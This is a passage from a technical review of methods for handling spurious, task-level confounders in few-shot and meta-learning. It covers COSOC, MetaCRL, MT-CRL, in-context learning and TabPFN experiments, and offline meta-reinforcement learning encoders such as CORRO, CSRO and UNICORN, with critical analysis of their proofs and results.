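At test time, COSOC takes seven crops of each image and finds the most similar crops among a class's support images. It sets those aside and repeats the search, producing a ranked list of shared patterns. A query's score for the class depends on how well its crops match the list, with earlier patterns counting more. When a class has only one support image, there are no others to compare it with, so COSOC skips the search and matches the query's crops directly.

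On the full Mini-ImageNet benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.3% with one shot and from 80.2% to 85.2% with five. The gains came from three sources:

| Change | 1-shot gain | 5-shot gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training with automatic crops | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Averaging several crops of each test image | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Matching shared patterns instead of averaging | 2.1 | 2.4 |

About a third of the gain comes from averaging over crops, which is a standard way to improve a classifier and doesn't identify the object, so that part has little to do with removing the background. With hand-made crops of the test images, the same trained network reached 72.7% and 87.4%, which suggests that the automatic search still misses some objects. The automatic search did better than three older algorithms that crop to the most noticeable part of an image, none of which improved on simple averaging at test time.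 Luo and colleagues point out that these algorithms can choose the wrong object, such as the man in a picture of a man walking a dog.

COSOC has a different weakness. It treats whatever most images of a class share as the object, even if that is a nuisance feature. This is reasonable for photographs of dogs in many settings, but in a majority hospital, 90% of diseased scans carry the scanner mark. If the mark forms its own cluster, it passes the 50% threshold for the diseased class, and the algorithm keeps it as part of the "object". In the healthy class, where only 10% of scans carry the mark, the algorithm discards it. A five-shot support set with four marked diseased scans would cause the same error in the test-time search. Reliable lung masks would avoid this error, but they would not remove traces of the scanner inside the lungs.

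## Separating the features each task needs: MetaCRL and its evidence

RIME and COSOC are designed to remove features that no task should use. The features that Wang and colleagues call task confounders are harder to handle because another task needs them. In the earlier example, a network has to keep the heart outline for the heart task, even though it can mislead the network about pneumonia. Their method, MetaCRL (Meta-learning Causal Representation Learner), is designed to give each task only the features it needs.

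### The transfer ratio

Wang and colleagues begin with the measure of negative transfer mentioned earlier. From MAML's starting point partway through training, let θⱼ be the parameters after adapting to task j alone, and θᵢⱼ the parameters after adapting to task i and then to task j. With Qⱼ as task j's query set, the transfer ratio is

Rᵢⱼ = L(θᵢⱼ; Qⱼ) / L(θⱼ; Qⱼ)

A ratio of 1.2 means that the detour through task i raised the loss on task j by 20%.

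Wang and colleagues drew 400 tasks from Mini-ImageNet, 300 for training and 100 for testing, and computed the ratio from the training tasks to each test task. The ratios generally improved as training went on, but some stayed above 1 throughout. They attribute these cases to spurious correlations between one task's features and another task's labels.

Incompatible starting points alone can produce a ratio above 1. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and each adaptation step moves it halfway to the best value for the task. The loss is the squared distance that remains. If the best value for task j is 1, one step moves the parameter to 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.25. If the best value for task i is −1, adapting to task i first moves the parameter to −0.5, and the step for task j then moves it to 0.25, which leaves a loss of 0.56. The ratio is 2.25, even though the model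 has no features and therefore no nuisance features.

Arbitrary class numbers can have the same effect. If class 1 means dogs in task i and buses in task j, the second adaptation has to undo some of what the last layer learned in the first. With 300 training tasks and 100 test tasks, there are also 30,000 pairs, so some of those ratios would exceed 1 by chance even if the first adaptation made no difference on average.

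The ratio can also miss a shortcut. If two tasks come from hospitals where the scanner mark correlates with disease, adapting to the first strengthens the learner's reliance on the mark, which lowers the loss on the second. The ratio then falls below 1, so the shared shortcut looks like positive transfer.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to real meta-training, where each update uses several tasks. For a given test task, they sorted the training tasks into helpful and harmful ones, then trained on batches with 4 helpful and 0 harmful tasks, 4 and 1, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. They found that the harm persisted when they trained on the tasks together. The first two mixtures give the cleanest comparison, because the second adds a harmful task without removing a helpful one. The result makes it less likely that the harm came only from adapting to two tasks in sequence, but it doesn't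 identify the cause.

### Why another task's features affect the best prediction

Wang and colleagues explain the harm with a theorem about two yes-or-no tasks. Let task i be detecting pneumonia and task j be detecting an enlarged heart. The labels Yᵢ and Yⱼ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree with probability p. The lung features Aᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean Yᵢμᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the heart features Aⱼ follow one with mean Yⱼμⱼ and variance σⱼ². Each set of features depends only on its own label.

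The evidence in each set of features reduces to one number:

sᵢ = μᵢ · Aᵢ / σᵢ² and sⱼ = μⱼ · Aⱼ / σⱼ²

The heart label is unknown when the learner predicts pneumonia, so Bayes' rule averages over its two values. For y = 1 or −1,

P(Yᵢ = y | Aᵢ, Aⱼ) ∝ exp(y sᵢ) · [p exp(y sⱼ) + (1 − p) exp(−y sⱼ)]

Dividing the result for y = 1 by the result for y = −1 and taking logarithms gives the log-odds of pneumonia:

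2sᵢ + log { [p exp(sⱼ) + (1 − p) exp(−sⱼ)] / [p exp(−sⱼ) + (1 − p) exp(sⱼ)] }

The second term is the heart's contribution. It is zero only when p is 0.5 or sⱼ is 0. When p is 1, it equals 2sⱼ, so the heart evidence counts in full. When p is between 0.5 and 1, it cannot exceed log(p/(1 − p)), because being certain about the heart still leaves some doubt about the lungs.

Take a patient whose lungs look fairly healthy (sᵢ = −0.5) and whose heart looks enlarged (sⱼ = 1):

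| How often the two labels agree (p) | Heart's contribution to the log-odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 73% |
| 90% | 1.42 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 27% |
| 10% | −1.42 | 8% |

A learner trained where the labels for the two diseases agree 90% of the time would diagnose pneumonia in this patient, which would be right in a similar hospital. In a hospital where the diseases are unrelated, the correct probability of pneumonia is 27%, but the learner would still predict 60%.

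The heart outline therefore behaves like the nuisance in the earlier two-feature example, although a designer can't simply delete it.

### The origin in multi-task learning

The argument comes from *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Multi-task learning trains one network to answer several fixed questions about the same example. In their illustration, a network learns both to detect cows and to recognise scenes. It has to represent the background to recognise scenes, and if most cows in the training images stand in pastures, it may also use the background to detect cows. Hu and colleagues call whatever makes the two labels correlate a label–label confounder.

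Hu and colleagues also tested the idea with correlations they controlled, which Wang and colleagues did not do. One dataset used artificial features like those in the theorem. The other placed two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit, and the pairs of digits in the test images never occurred in training. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each prediction responds to small changes in each feature, and defined a spurious score as the share of that response from features irrelevant to the task.

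| Data | Training | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the correlation changed | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial features | One task at a time | 93.1% | 90.6% | 0.13 |
| Artificial features | Both tasks together | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Two digits | One task at a time | 98.1% | 87.4% | 0.26 |
| Two digits | Both tasks together | 98.7% | 84.6% | 0.33 |

Joint training improved accuracy on the training data, so the networks could fit both tasks, but it lowered accuracy after the correlation changed. The differences are only 2 to 3 points, but the set-up rules out several explanations that the transfer ratio cannot. Hu and colleagues also report that the gap widened with more tasks, reaching 71.9% against 79.7% with eight. They label those results as coming from the artificial features, but the two-task figures are identical to those for digits in the table above, so one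 of the labels must be wrong.

Their remedy, MT-CRL, splits the network into modules and learns how much each task should use each one. Three penalties discourage correlated modules, tasks that use many modules, and modules whose usefulness differs between the training and validation data. On five multi-task benchmarks, MT-CRL beat ordinary joint training by 5.5% on average, while the best other method beat it by 3.5%. Without the third penalty, MT-CRL beat joint training by 3.0%. That penalty relies on differences between the training and validation sets, so Hu and colleagues tried to create them by splitting the data by, for example, date, building or city.

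In one film-ratings example, the network used such a module to predict ratings of children's films, although the module made predictions worse on the validation data. The title words that most affected the module included "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that the link is the word "club", which appears in some children's titles and often occurs with "strip" and "die" in the titles of crime and war films.

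### Gaps in the proof

The theorem's main claim is correct and follows from the general log-odds. Wang and colleagues' proof gives a general formula but works out only two cases, p = 0.5 and p = 1, and treats the second as proof for every value other than 0.5. The printed formula is also inverted, so it gives the probability of the opposite label. Hu and colleagues' proof contains the same slip, which doesn't affect which features matter.

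The theorem's second claim is that with limited data, the optimal classifier uses the other task's features even when p is 0.5. But the proof doesn't involve the amount of data, and it shows that the optimal classifier's weight on those features is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues make a more careful claim, about the *trained* classifier, and support it with an argument from linear regression. If an irrelevant feature is added to a regression, its fitted weight is almost never exactly zero, because the feature correlates slightly with the noise in the labels by chance.

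This is ordinary overfitting. With n examples, features of unit variance and label noise of standard deviation σ, the stray weight is typically about σ/√n, or 0.1 for 100 examples when σ is 1. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so unlike a scanner policy, it doesn't bias every task in the same direction.

The most serious gap is between the theorem and few-shot benchmarks. The agreement probability p is defined only if each example has a label for both tasks. A chest X-ray can show both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, so the hospital tasks with fixed labels meet this condition. In Mini-ImageNet, a photograph of a dog has no label in a task about buses and crabs. Wang and colleagues measured negative transfer on Mini-ImageNet, where p is undefined, so the theorem can't explain their results without further assumptions.

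### How MetaCRL works

MetaCRL adds two parts to an ordinary few-shot learner. The first is a factor matrix Ξ, which recombines the embedding f(x) into a list of factors. The second is the grouping function m, a small network that decides how much weight each factor gets in a task. For task i,

factors of image x: u(x) = Ξᵀ f(x)

weights for the task: wᵢ = normalise(m(Ξᵀ f(x̄ᵢ)))

prediction: h(wᵢ ⊙ u(x))

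where x̄ᵢ is the average of all the task's images, h is the classifier and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the factors were lung shadowing, heart size and the scanner mark, good weights for pneumonia would be close to (1, 0, 0).

Three penalties are meant to produce such weights. The first makes the columns of Ξ perpendicular, so that each stands for a different factor. The second keeps the grouping function's outputs small, so that a task uses few factors. The third, an entropy term, should keep all tasks from using the same factors. The last two closely resemble the penalties in MT-CRL.

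As printed, none of the three formulas fully does what it is meant to do. The first adds up the products ΞₐᵀΞ_b for all pairs of columns without squaring them, so columns that point in opposite directions score better than perpendicular ones. A network can satisfy the second by shrinking all the outputs equally, if the normalisation step then scales them back up. The third spreads weight evenly over tasks, whereas Hu and colleagues' version spreads it over modules. The released code may differ from the formulas, but even perpendicular columns don't guarantee separate factors, because the identity matrix has perpendicular columns and leaves the embedding unchanged.

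Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the learner goes through its usual inner and outer loops while Ξ and the grouping function stay fixed. In the second, the learner stays fixed while Ξ and the grouping function go through their own inner and outer loops. The inner loop updates them with a gradient step on the support sets, and the outer loop adjusts them so that the result of that step works on the query sets.

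Wang and colleagues argue that this second step selects causal factors. They treat the support and query sets as two different distributions, and reason that a factor useful in both must be causally related to the label. This test relies on the principle of invariance, which requires the misleading correlation to change between the distributions. But a task-level confounder normally creates the same correlation in both sets, so the scanner mark would count as causal. Query sets with a different correlation, like those SPUME builds, would make the test meaningful.

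The grouping function also receives only the average image, without labels, so the weights can't reflect what each task is meant to predict. Suppose the pneumonia task and the heart task use the same set of X-rays. Their average image is the same, so their weights are the same, and MetaCRL can't give lung features to one task and heart features to the other. This is exactly the situation in the theorem. The average image may be more useful when tasks contain different kinds of object, as in Mini-ImageNet.

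The average also includes the query images. A system that diagnoses one patient at a time would have to compute the average from the support set alone or from the support set and that one patient.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Wang and colleagues added MetaCRL to several learners and compared it with MetaMix and Dropout-Bins, two earlier remedies for memorisation. These are the results with MAML. The sine-wave figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

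| Added to MAML | Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | Sine waves, 5 examples | Sine waves, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.16 ± 1.70% | 51.95 ± 0.97% | 0.593 ± 0.120 | 0.166 ± 0.061 |
| MetaMix | 38.97 ± 1.81% | 58.96 ± 0.95% | 0.476 ± 0.109 | 0.085 ± 0.024 |
| Dropout-Bins | 39.66 ± 1.74% | 59.32 ± 0.93% | 0.452 ± 0.081 | 0.062 ± 0.017 |
| MetaCRL | 41.55 ± 1.76% | 60.01 ± 0.95% | 0.440 ± 0.079 | 0.054 ± 0.018 |

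MetaCRL clearly improves on plain MAML for images, but its lead over Dropout-Bins is much less certain. In one-shot tasks the difference is 1.9 points, with an interval of about ±2.5 points if the two methods' errors are independent. Testing both methods on identical tasks could narrow that interval. On the sine waves, their intervals overlap almost completely. MetaCRL's one-shot lead over Dropout-Bins on Mini-ImageNet is largest with MAML, and is between 0.4 and 1.0 points with the other four learners.

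The paper reports two accuracies for MetaCRL with prototypical networks on 20-way one-shot Omniglot, 91.3% in one table and 93.1% in another. The difference suggests how much such figures can vary, and it is larger than MetaCRL's lead over Dropout-Bins in most of the comparisons.

Much of MetaCRL's gain over plain MAML could come from reducing memorisation. The Mini-ImageNet scores for MAML, MR-MAML, MetaMix and Dropout-Bins are all within half a point of those Jiang and colleagues obtained with fixed labels, and far below the 48.7% MAML reached with shuffled labels. The experiments therefore probably used fixed labels, which make memorisation easy. When Wang and colleagues combined MetaCRL with MetaMix, the score was 41.57%, compared with 41.55% for MetaCRL alone. If MetaMix reduced memorisation and MetaCRL removed something unrelated, I would expect the two gains to add up at least partly.

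Even with both kinds of penalty switched off, MetaCRL did clearly better than the base learner, which also suggests that something other than the proposed mechanism contributes to its gains. Wang and colleagues credit the two-level update, but the extra network and the task-dependent weights could also be responsible. A control with the same added parts but ordinary training would help to separate these explanations.

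### The TC tasks

The most distinctive evidence comes from a special set of tasks called TC, for "task confounder". It has 50 groups of tasks, 300 tasks in all, that Wang and colleagues chose because they showed negative transfer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when each method was added to a learner. (MetaSGD also learns the step sizes for adaptation, and T-NET learns which directions the steps should take.)

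| Learner | MetaMix | Dropout-Bins | MetaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | +0.42 | −0.14 | +4.12 |
| ANIL | −0.10 | +0.97 | +3.56 |
| MetaSGD | +0.05 | +1.08 | +6.19 |
| T-NET | +0.28 | +1.03 | +4.65 |

Tasks chosen for poor results tend to do better when tested again, because some of the poor results were bad luck. This effect can't fully explain MetaCRL's gains on TC, since MetaMix and Dropout-Bins gained almost nothing on the same tasks. MetaCRL seems to do something on TC that the other two methods don't.

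It's hard to say what the TC results show, because the paper gives two accounts of how the tasks were selected. The main text says they had shown negative transfer in the transfer-ratio experiment, which used Mini-ImageNet. The appendix says they came from both Mini-ImageNet and Omniglot, and that Wang and colleagues looked for cases where training and test accuracy both fell in models trained with batches of 10 and 20 tasks. The section that the appendix cites for this describes no such comparison. Negative transfer also belongs to a pair of tasks, so the result depends on which tasks were used for training and which for testing, and neither account specifies this. The TC results also lack confidence intervals and baseline accuracies.

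On either description, the TC tasks were selected because they caused harm, not because they contained a known feature. Some may involve a misleading feature, while others may need a different starting point, as in the one-parameter example. After adding MetaCRL, Wang and colleagues found almost no transfer ratios above 1, but this result is ambiguous in the same way. They did not compare matched, neutral and reversed tasks, which would show whether the learner had stopped using a particular feature.

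### Later work

*Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from an overlapping team, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same derivation. It states that a classifier does better when it gives weight to another task's features, whatever the correlation between the labels, and that more similar tasks should get more weight. But in the paper's proof, those features get zero weight when p is 0.5. The proof also makes an assumption about the similarity between tasks, but similarity does not appear in the formulas that follow.

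Their method, TRLearner, encourages tasks to share information. For each task in a batch, it averages the predictions that models adapted to the other tasks make on that task's queries, giving more weight to similar tasks, and penalises errors in the average. With MAML on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, TRLearner scored 42.86 ± 1.83%, about the same as MetaCRL's 41.55 ± 1.76%.

The two lessons are compatible in principle, because another task's features help as long as the relation between the labels holds and hurt once it changes. On Mini-ImageNet, a method designed to separate tasks and one designed to connect them both improve on MAML by 8 to 10 points, which suggests that the benchmark's scores can't be used to distinguish the two approaches.

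Chai, Lu and Wang (2025) return to the multi-task setting in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*. They object that earlier methods depend on how researchers construct the shifts between datasets. Their method first identifies which tasks are spurious for a given task by comparing the correlation between the task labels in the original data with the correlation after resampling the data class by class. It then fine-tunes each task's predictor to ignore information about its spurious tasks. On six benchmarks, it generalised better than the comparison methods.

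For hospital data with several diagnoses per scan, this approach has an advantage over MetaCRL's grouping function because it uses labels to decide which tasks conflict. But it could remove too much information. Heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs, so a predictor for fluid that discards all information about the heart loses some real evidence. The results also come from a multi-task network, which is trained and used on the same tasks, so they don't show how well the approach would work for a new disease with five labelled scans.

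I know of no independent replication of MetaCRL. The follow-up doesn't count as one because it comes from an overlapping team and repeats the earlier MetaCRL scores on Mini-ImageNet, Omniglot and the sine waves, including the intervals. It does add tests in which learners trained on Mini-ImageNet classify birds and places. MetaCRL with MAML scored 38.2% on birds and 35.4% on places, compared with 37.4% and 33.7% for Dropout-Bins.

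Hu and colleagues' paired digits would be a good way for an outside group to test MetaCRL. Some few-shot tasks could be about the left digit and others about the right, and the relation between the two digits could change from training to testing. Both kinds of task could use the same images, so the experiment would also show how much it matters that the grouping function can't see the labels.

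## Shared shortcuts in in-context learning and offline reinforcement learning

In in-context learning, a sequence model such as a transformer reads the support examples, their labels and the query as one sequence, then predicts the query's label in a single pass. It can adapt to a new task without updating its weights or computing class averages. Training on millions of such sequences replaces the outer loop, so the weights can hold the same kind of prior as a MAML starting point. If a nuisance feature predicts the right label in nearly all the training sequences, the model can learn to rely on that feature by default, and the examples in a new sequence then have to override that default.

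A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that can use their own history in a new task as context and that perform better as that history grows. When the training data are logs of other agents' behaviour, those agents' habits can become the nuisance variable.

### Training sequences with a planted nuisance

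In the bird experiment described earlier, ordinary training produced a transformer that ignored its context, so Harutyunyan and colleagues changed the training sequences. In each class, 10% of the labelled birds have the unusual background, and ordinary training draws the query from the same mix. The modified sequences include a separate query after every labelled example, and half of these queries have the unusual background, so the background doesn't predict the bird. Later positions in the sequence cannot attend to the queries, which allows one pass to test the model at every support-set size up to 512. SPUME's training tasks use a similar mismatch between support and query sets.

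When the embedding dimensions were also shuffled, this model beat ordinary training and worst-group training at almost every support-set size. A nearest-neighbour rule did better than the model except when there were few examples.

To find out what the model had learned, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the same model on sequences labelled by background, so that the bird became the nuisance feature. Its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they also balanced the sequences so that the bird type was uninformative, accuracy was still only 58.5%. They concluded that the model had learned to ignore backgrounds in particular, rather than to detect unreliable features in general. The 58.5% is weak evidence by itself, because the background was already hard to read from these embeddings. But the background also became harder to recover from the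 network's later layers, which did not happen with ordinary training.

A more general learner needs training tasks with different nuisances. Harutyunyan and colleagues generated such tasks from photographs of 239 plant and animal categories, holding out 48 for testing. Each sequence used two categories and a random set of up to 199 embedding coordinates. In 10% of each category's support images, they replaced those coordinates with values from the other category. The coordinates therefore matched the label 90% of the time in the support set, but only 50% in the queries. The categories and coordinates changed between sequences, while the two percentages stayed the same.

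After training on four million sequences, the model was almost as accurate on altered images of new categories as on unaltered ones. Its best version matched or beat the standard methods when given 32 or more support examples. That version also received a label for each support example indicating whether it was altered, and it sometimes had to repeat the label of an example it had already seen.

This robustness carried over to the bird photographs, but not to the version with the strong background signal, where the model failed completely. When the researchers increased the signal gradually, the model remained robust until the signal was about 40% as large as an average embedding. The model seems to have learned to handle nuisances that resemble the ones in its training.

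These experiments don't include fully reversed tasks. The closest results are for queries that contradict a matched support set, as in the earlier test where accuracy on the unusual birds was 0%. For the generated tasks, "reversed" would have no clear meaning, because no coordinate favours a particular label across sequences.

### Tables and a hospital artefact

TabPFN applies in-context learning to tables. It is trained on synthetic tables generated by random causal models, then predicts the missing labels in a real table from its labelled rows. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) suggests that training on such data might reduce the model's reliance on spurious correlations, but notes that its fairness under those correlations had not been evaluated in detail.

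Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, tested TabPFN with a planted artefact. Each patient's record contains a health signal C, an artefact S from the hospital's equipment, and noise. A hidden factor U, such as demographics, affects both the artefact and the patient's recovery Y. With a single health measurement,

S = β_S U + √(1 − β_S²) ε_S + μ_e

Y = C + β_Y U + ε

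where μ_e is the hospital's own offset, the β terms are fixed strengths, and the ε terms are random noise. All the labelled examples come from one hospital. The researchers replace a query's artefact with one from another hospital and record how far the prediction moves, then do the same for the health signal. The causal sensitivity ratio, CSR, is the average movement from the first replacement divided by the average movement from the second.

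For ridge regression, a linear method fitted to the labelled examples, they derive

CSR = α²/(α² + λ) · ρ_S/ρ_C · (1 + λ)κ

Here α is the scale of the artefact in the record, λ is the regularisation strength, and ρ_S and ρ_C are the covariances of the two signals with recovery. κ depends on how much the hospitals' offsets differ. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, so a larger support set from the same hospital cannot remove the problem. In simulations where the artefact was highly predictive, larger support sets raised the ratio by up to 1.74 times. TabPFN relied on the artefact less than ridge regression did in most settings, but more when the artefact was strong.

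Two details limit what these results show about shortcuts. First, κ was about 1.5, so a model that weights both signals equally scores about 1.5, and a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't mean that the artefact dominates. Second, Vlontzos and colleagues write that the correlation breaks down at a new hospital, but their equations use the same β_S everywhere and change only the artefact's average level, which is closer to a change of domain than to a reversed task. With α = 1, ρ_S = 0.5 and offsets that differ by 1.5, ridge regression would shift every prediction at the new hospital by about 0.75 without changing the ranking of patients there.

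Their more effective remedy, S-swap, changes the artefact in the labelled examples but keeps the labels, which weakens the correlation between the two without retraining the model. It reduced reliance on the artefact by 74% for ridge regression and 98.8% for TabPFN, and TabPFN's sensitivity to the health signal rose 8.4-fold. If the 98.8% refers to the CSR, which has sensitivity to the health signal as its denominator, that rise alone would account for an 88% reduction, and sensitivity to the artefact would have fallen by about 90%.

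The confounder in this experiment is in the support set. Ridge regression has no meta-training, and TabPFN's synthetic tables did not contain this artefact, so the results don't show a nuisance rule learned across tasks. Testing for such a rule would require adding the artefact to the synthetic tables.

*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does change the synthetic tables, though for a different purpose. Half of its training tasks mix rows from up to four related environments, without telling the model which environment each row came from. It creates these environments by resampling rows or changing how some columns are generated. TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11 of its benchmark suites, but these are ordinary prediction benchmarks without a planted nuisance. Its support and query rows also come from the same mix of environments, so a column that predicts the label on average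 remains useful. The balanced queries in the bird experiment remove that advantage.

### Mistaking the policy for the task

In reinforcement learning, a task is an environment with its own rewards or physics. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its return is the total reward over an episode.

In offline meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on logs of such steps from a few dozen tasks and cannot collect more. Each task's log comes from a different behaviour policy, usually an agent trained on that task. An encoder turns some of the steps, which act as the support set, into a task representation z, and the learned policy chooses actions based on the state s and z.

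Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end. At each step it moves left or right and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is 1 for 80% of moves towards the goal and 20% of moves away from it. In the training logs, the behaviour policy moves towards the goal 95% of the time.

An encoder that has to tell the two tasks apart can use both the moves and the rewards. A move to the right is 19 times as likely in the right-goal log as in the left-goal log. If that move brings no reward, the missing reward favours the left goal by 4 to 1, but the move and the missing reward together still favour the right goal by 19 to 4. On average, a move provides 0.71 bits about which log it came from, and the reward adds only 0.06. Training therefore does little to push the encoder to use the rewards.

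Now suppose the goal is on the left and a new policy collects five steps by always moving right, earning a reward on one step and nothing on the other four. The rewards alone favour the left goal by 4³, or 64 to 1. But an encoder that also uses the moves multiplies the odds of the right goal by 19 at every step, so it favours the right goal by 19⁵/64, or about 39,000 to 1. More steps of this kind would usually raise the odds it gives the wrong goal even further.

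If the new policy moves at random, the evidence from left and right moves mostly cancels. Three moves to the right and two to the left leave a single factor of 19 in favour of the right goal. If four of the five rewards still point to the left goal, the encoder now favours the left goal by 64 to 19.

The data an agent collects at test time can also mislead it. *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a task called Point-Robot, in which the goals lie on a semicircle and each log contains only paths towards its goal. At test time, the usual procedure starts with a random z, which sends the agent in some direction. The encoder then treats that direction as evidence of where the goal is. The paper measured the effect on FOCAL, a 2021 algorithm that pulls together the representations of data from the same task and pushes apart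 those from different tasks. FOCAL's return was −4.4 when the context came from existing logs and −14.9 when the agent collected its own.

### CORRO and CSRO

In *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Yuan and Lu (2022) designed CORRO to make the moves uninformative about the task. Its encoder represents one step at a time instead of a whole path. In training, it has to match two steps from the same task and distinguish them from steps with the same state and action but a reward and next state from other tasks. In the corridor, it would compare a rewarded move to the right with an unrewarded one, so it couldn't use the direction to tell the tasks apart.

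The logs rarely contain the same state and action in several tasks, so CORRO generates the comparison steps, either by training a generative model on all the logs or by adding random noise to the rewards.

Yuan and Lu tested the learners with context from three sources: a policy trained on the test task itself, policies trained on arbitrary tasks, and a random policy. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, a simulated runner must match a target speed, and in Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot must walk in a given direction. Higher returns in the table are better, so a negative return is better the closer it is to zero.

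| Environment | Method | Same task's policy | Other policies | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Ant-Dir | FOCAL | 109.8 | 53.5 | 89.8 |
| Ant-Dir | CORRO | 156.8 | 154.7 | 163.0 |
| Point-Robot | FOCAL | −6.1 | −7.3 | −8.6 |
| Point-Robot | CORRO | −5.2 | −6.4 | −5.6 |

FOCAL's large loss on Half-Cheetah-Vel nearly disappears when the context comes from random actions, as we would expect from the corridor example. Such context doesn't help FOCAL on Point-Robot, where its return is close to the −9 of an agent that always acts randomly.

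CORRO keeps most of its advantage over FOCAL on Half-Cheetah-Vel without the matched comparisons. A version that encoded single steps but compared them with ordinary steps from other tasks scored −97.6 with unfamiliar policies, 107 points better than FOCAL. The matched comparisons added only another 8 points. The generative model failed on Point-Robot, with a return of −9.4. The logs for different goals hardly overlap there, so the model had no data on what reward a given move would get in another task. CORRO's Point-Robot results in the table therefore use noisy rewards instead of the generative model.

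Gao and colleagues' method, CSRO, keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty on the information z contains about the state s and action a. A second network learns to predict z from s and a, and the encoder learns to make this prediction harder. RIME uses its critic in a similar way for a recorded nuisance. At test time, the agent starts with random actions and uses z only after it has collected some data.

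On Point-Robot, the penalty improved the return from FOCAL's −14.9 to −9.2, and the random start improved it further to −6.4. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, the penalty alone made almost no difference (−68.5, compared with FOCAL's −69.5). With the random start, CSRO scored −48.4 and FOCAL −60.9. Random starts also helped nearly all the other methods, but BOReL did much worse with them on Half-Cheetah-Vel.

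### UNICORN and later methods

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain how these methods are related. They divide the context X into a behaviour part X_b, the states and actions, and a task part X_t, the rewards and next states. Then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

where I is mutual information and Z is the task representation. If M is the true task, they prove that, up to a constant,

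I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X)

The goal is to maximise the middle quantity. FOCAL maximises the upper bound, which an encoder can increase just by recording the behaviour policy. CORRO maximises the lower bound, and CSRO maximises a mixture of the two bounds. The lower bound can exclude useful information, because when tasks differ in their physics, the states an agent reaches are real evidence about the task.

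Their own method, UNICORN, also combines the two bounds. In its self-supervised version, a decoder predicts the reward and next state from z, s and a. Since the decoder already receives the action, z improves the predictions only by supplying what the action doesn't reveal, such as whether moving right earns a reward. The method adds a weighted version of FOCAL's loss, which can still favor a z that records the policy.

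UNICORN's clearest gain was on Half-Cheetah-Dir, where the runner must run in a given direction. Its return was 1,307 with familiar context and 1,296 with context from policies trained on all the tasks. CSRO's return fell from 1,180 to 458, FOCAL's from 1,186 to 861, and CORRO's from 704 to 245. Differences elsewhere were often small. On Ant-Dir with context from unfamiliar policies, UNICORN scored 236 and CSRO 233. CSRO did better on a robot-arm task.

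Li and colleagues describe steady progress from FOCAL through CORRO and CSRO to UNICORN, but their results don't fully support this. With unfamiliar policies, FOCAL beat CORRO in five of their six environments, whereas CORRO had beaten FOCAL in all five of Yuan and Lu's. The two papers used different algorithms to train the policies, which could explain the disagreement and makes the ranking in either paper hard to rely on.

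The experiments also connect this problem to in-context learning. The score of Prompt-DT, a transformer that reads part of a logged path as a prompt, fell from 1,176 to −25 on Half-Cheetah-Dir when the prompt came from unfamiliar policies. A similar transformer's score fell only from 1,233 to 1,186 with UNICORN's task representation, but from 1,209 to 652 with FOCAL's. How the representation was trained therefore mattered a great deal, even with the same kind of sequence model.

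Other researchers have tried different ways to remove the policy's influence on the task representation, z. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that earlier contrastive methods don't eliminate the link between policy and task. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains z so that the logged actions are as hard as possible to predict from it. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) instead train the representation to support predictions several steps ahead. They argue that contrastive methods can tell tasks apart without learning how each task works.

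*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaSTAR, a method that also relies on prediction. A transformer learns to predict what happens next in each task and summarises the history as z. The table compares MetaSTAR's returns with UNICORN's. The number before each arrow is the return with context from existing logs, and the number after it is the return with context that the agent collected itself. Rewards are rare in the sparse version of Point-Robot.

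| Environment | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Point-Robot, sparse | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |

MetaSTAR loses almost no return on Ant-Dir, but it still loses half on the sparse Point-Robot task and does no better than UNICORN on Half-Cheetah-Vel. Part of its success may not come from the representation, because MetaSTAR also trains its policy on imagined experience and penalises actions that the logs don't support. Qian and colleagues found that removing this part of the method hurt performance in many environments.

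### Breaking the confounder with new data

The definition of a task-level confounder fits both settings:

| | Bird sequences | Offline meta-reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Task group | Sequences from one photograph collection | The collection of training logs |
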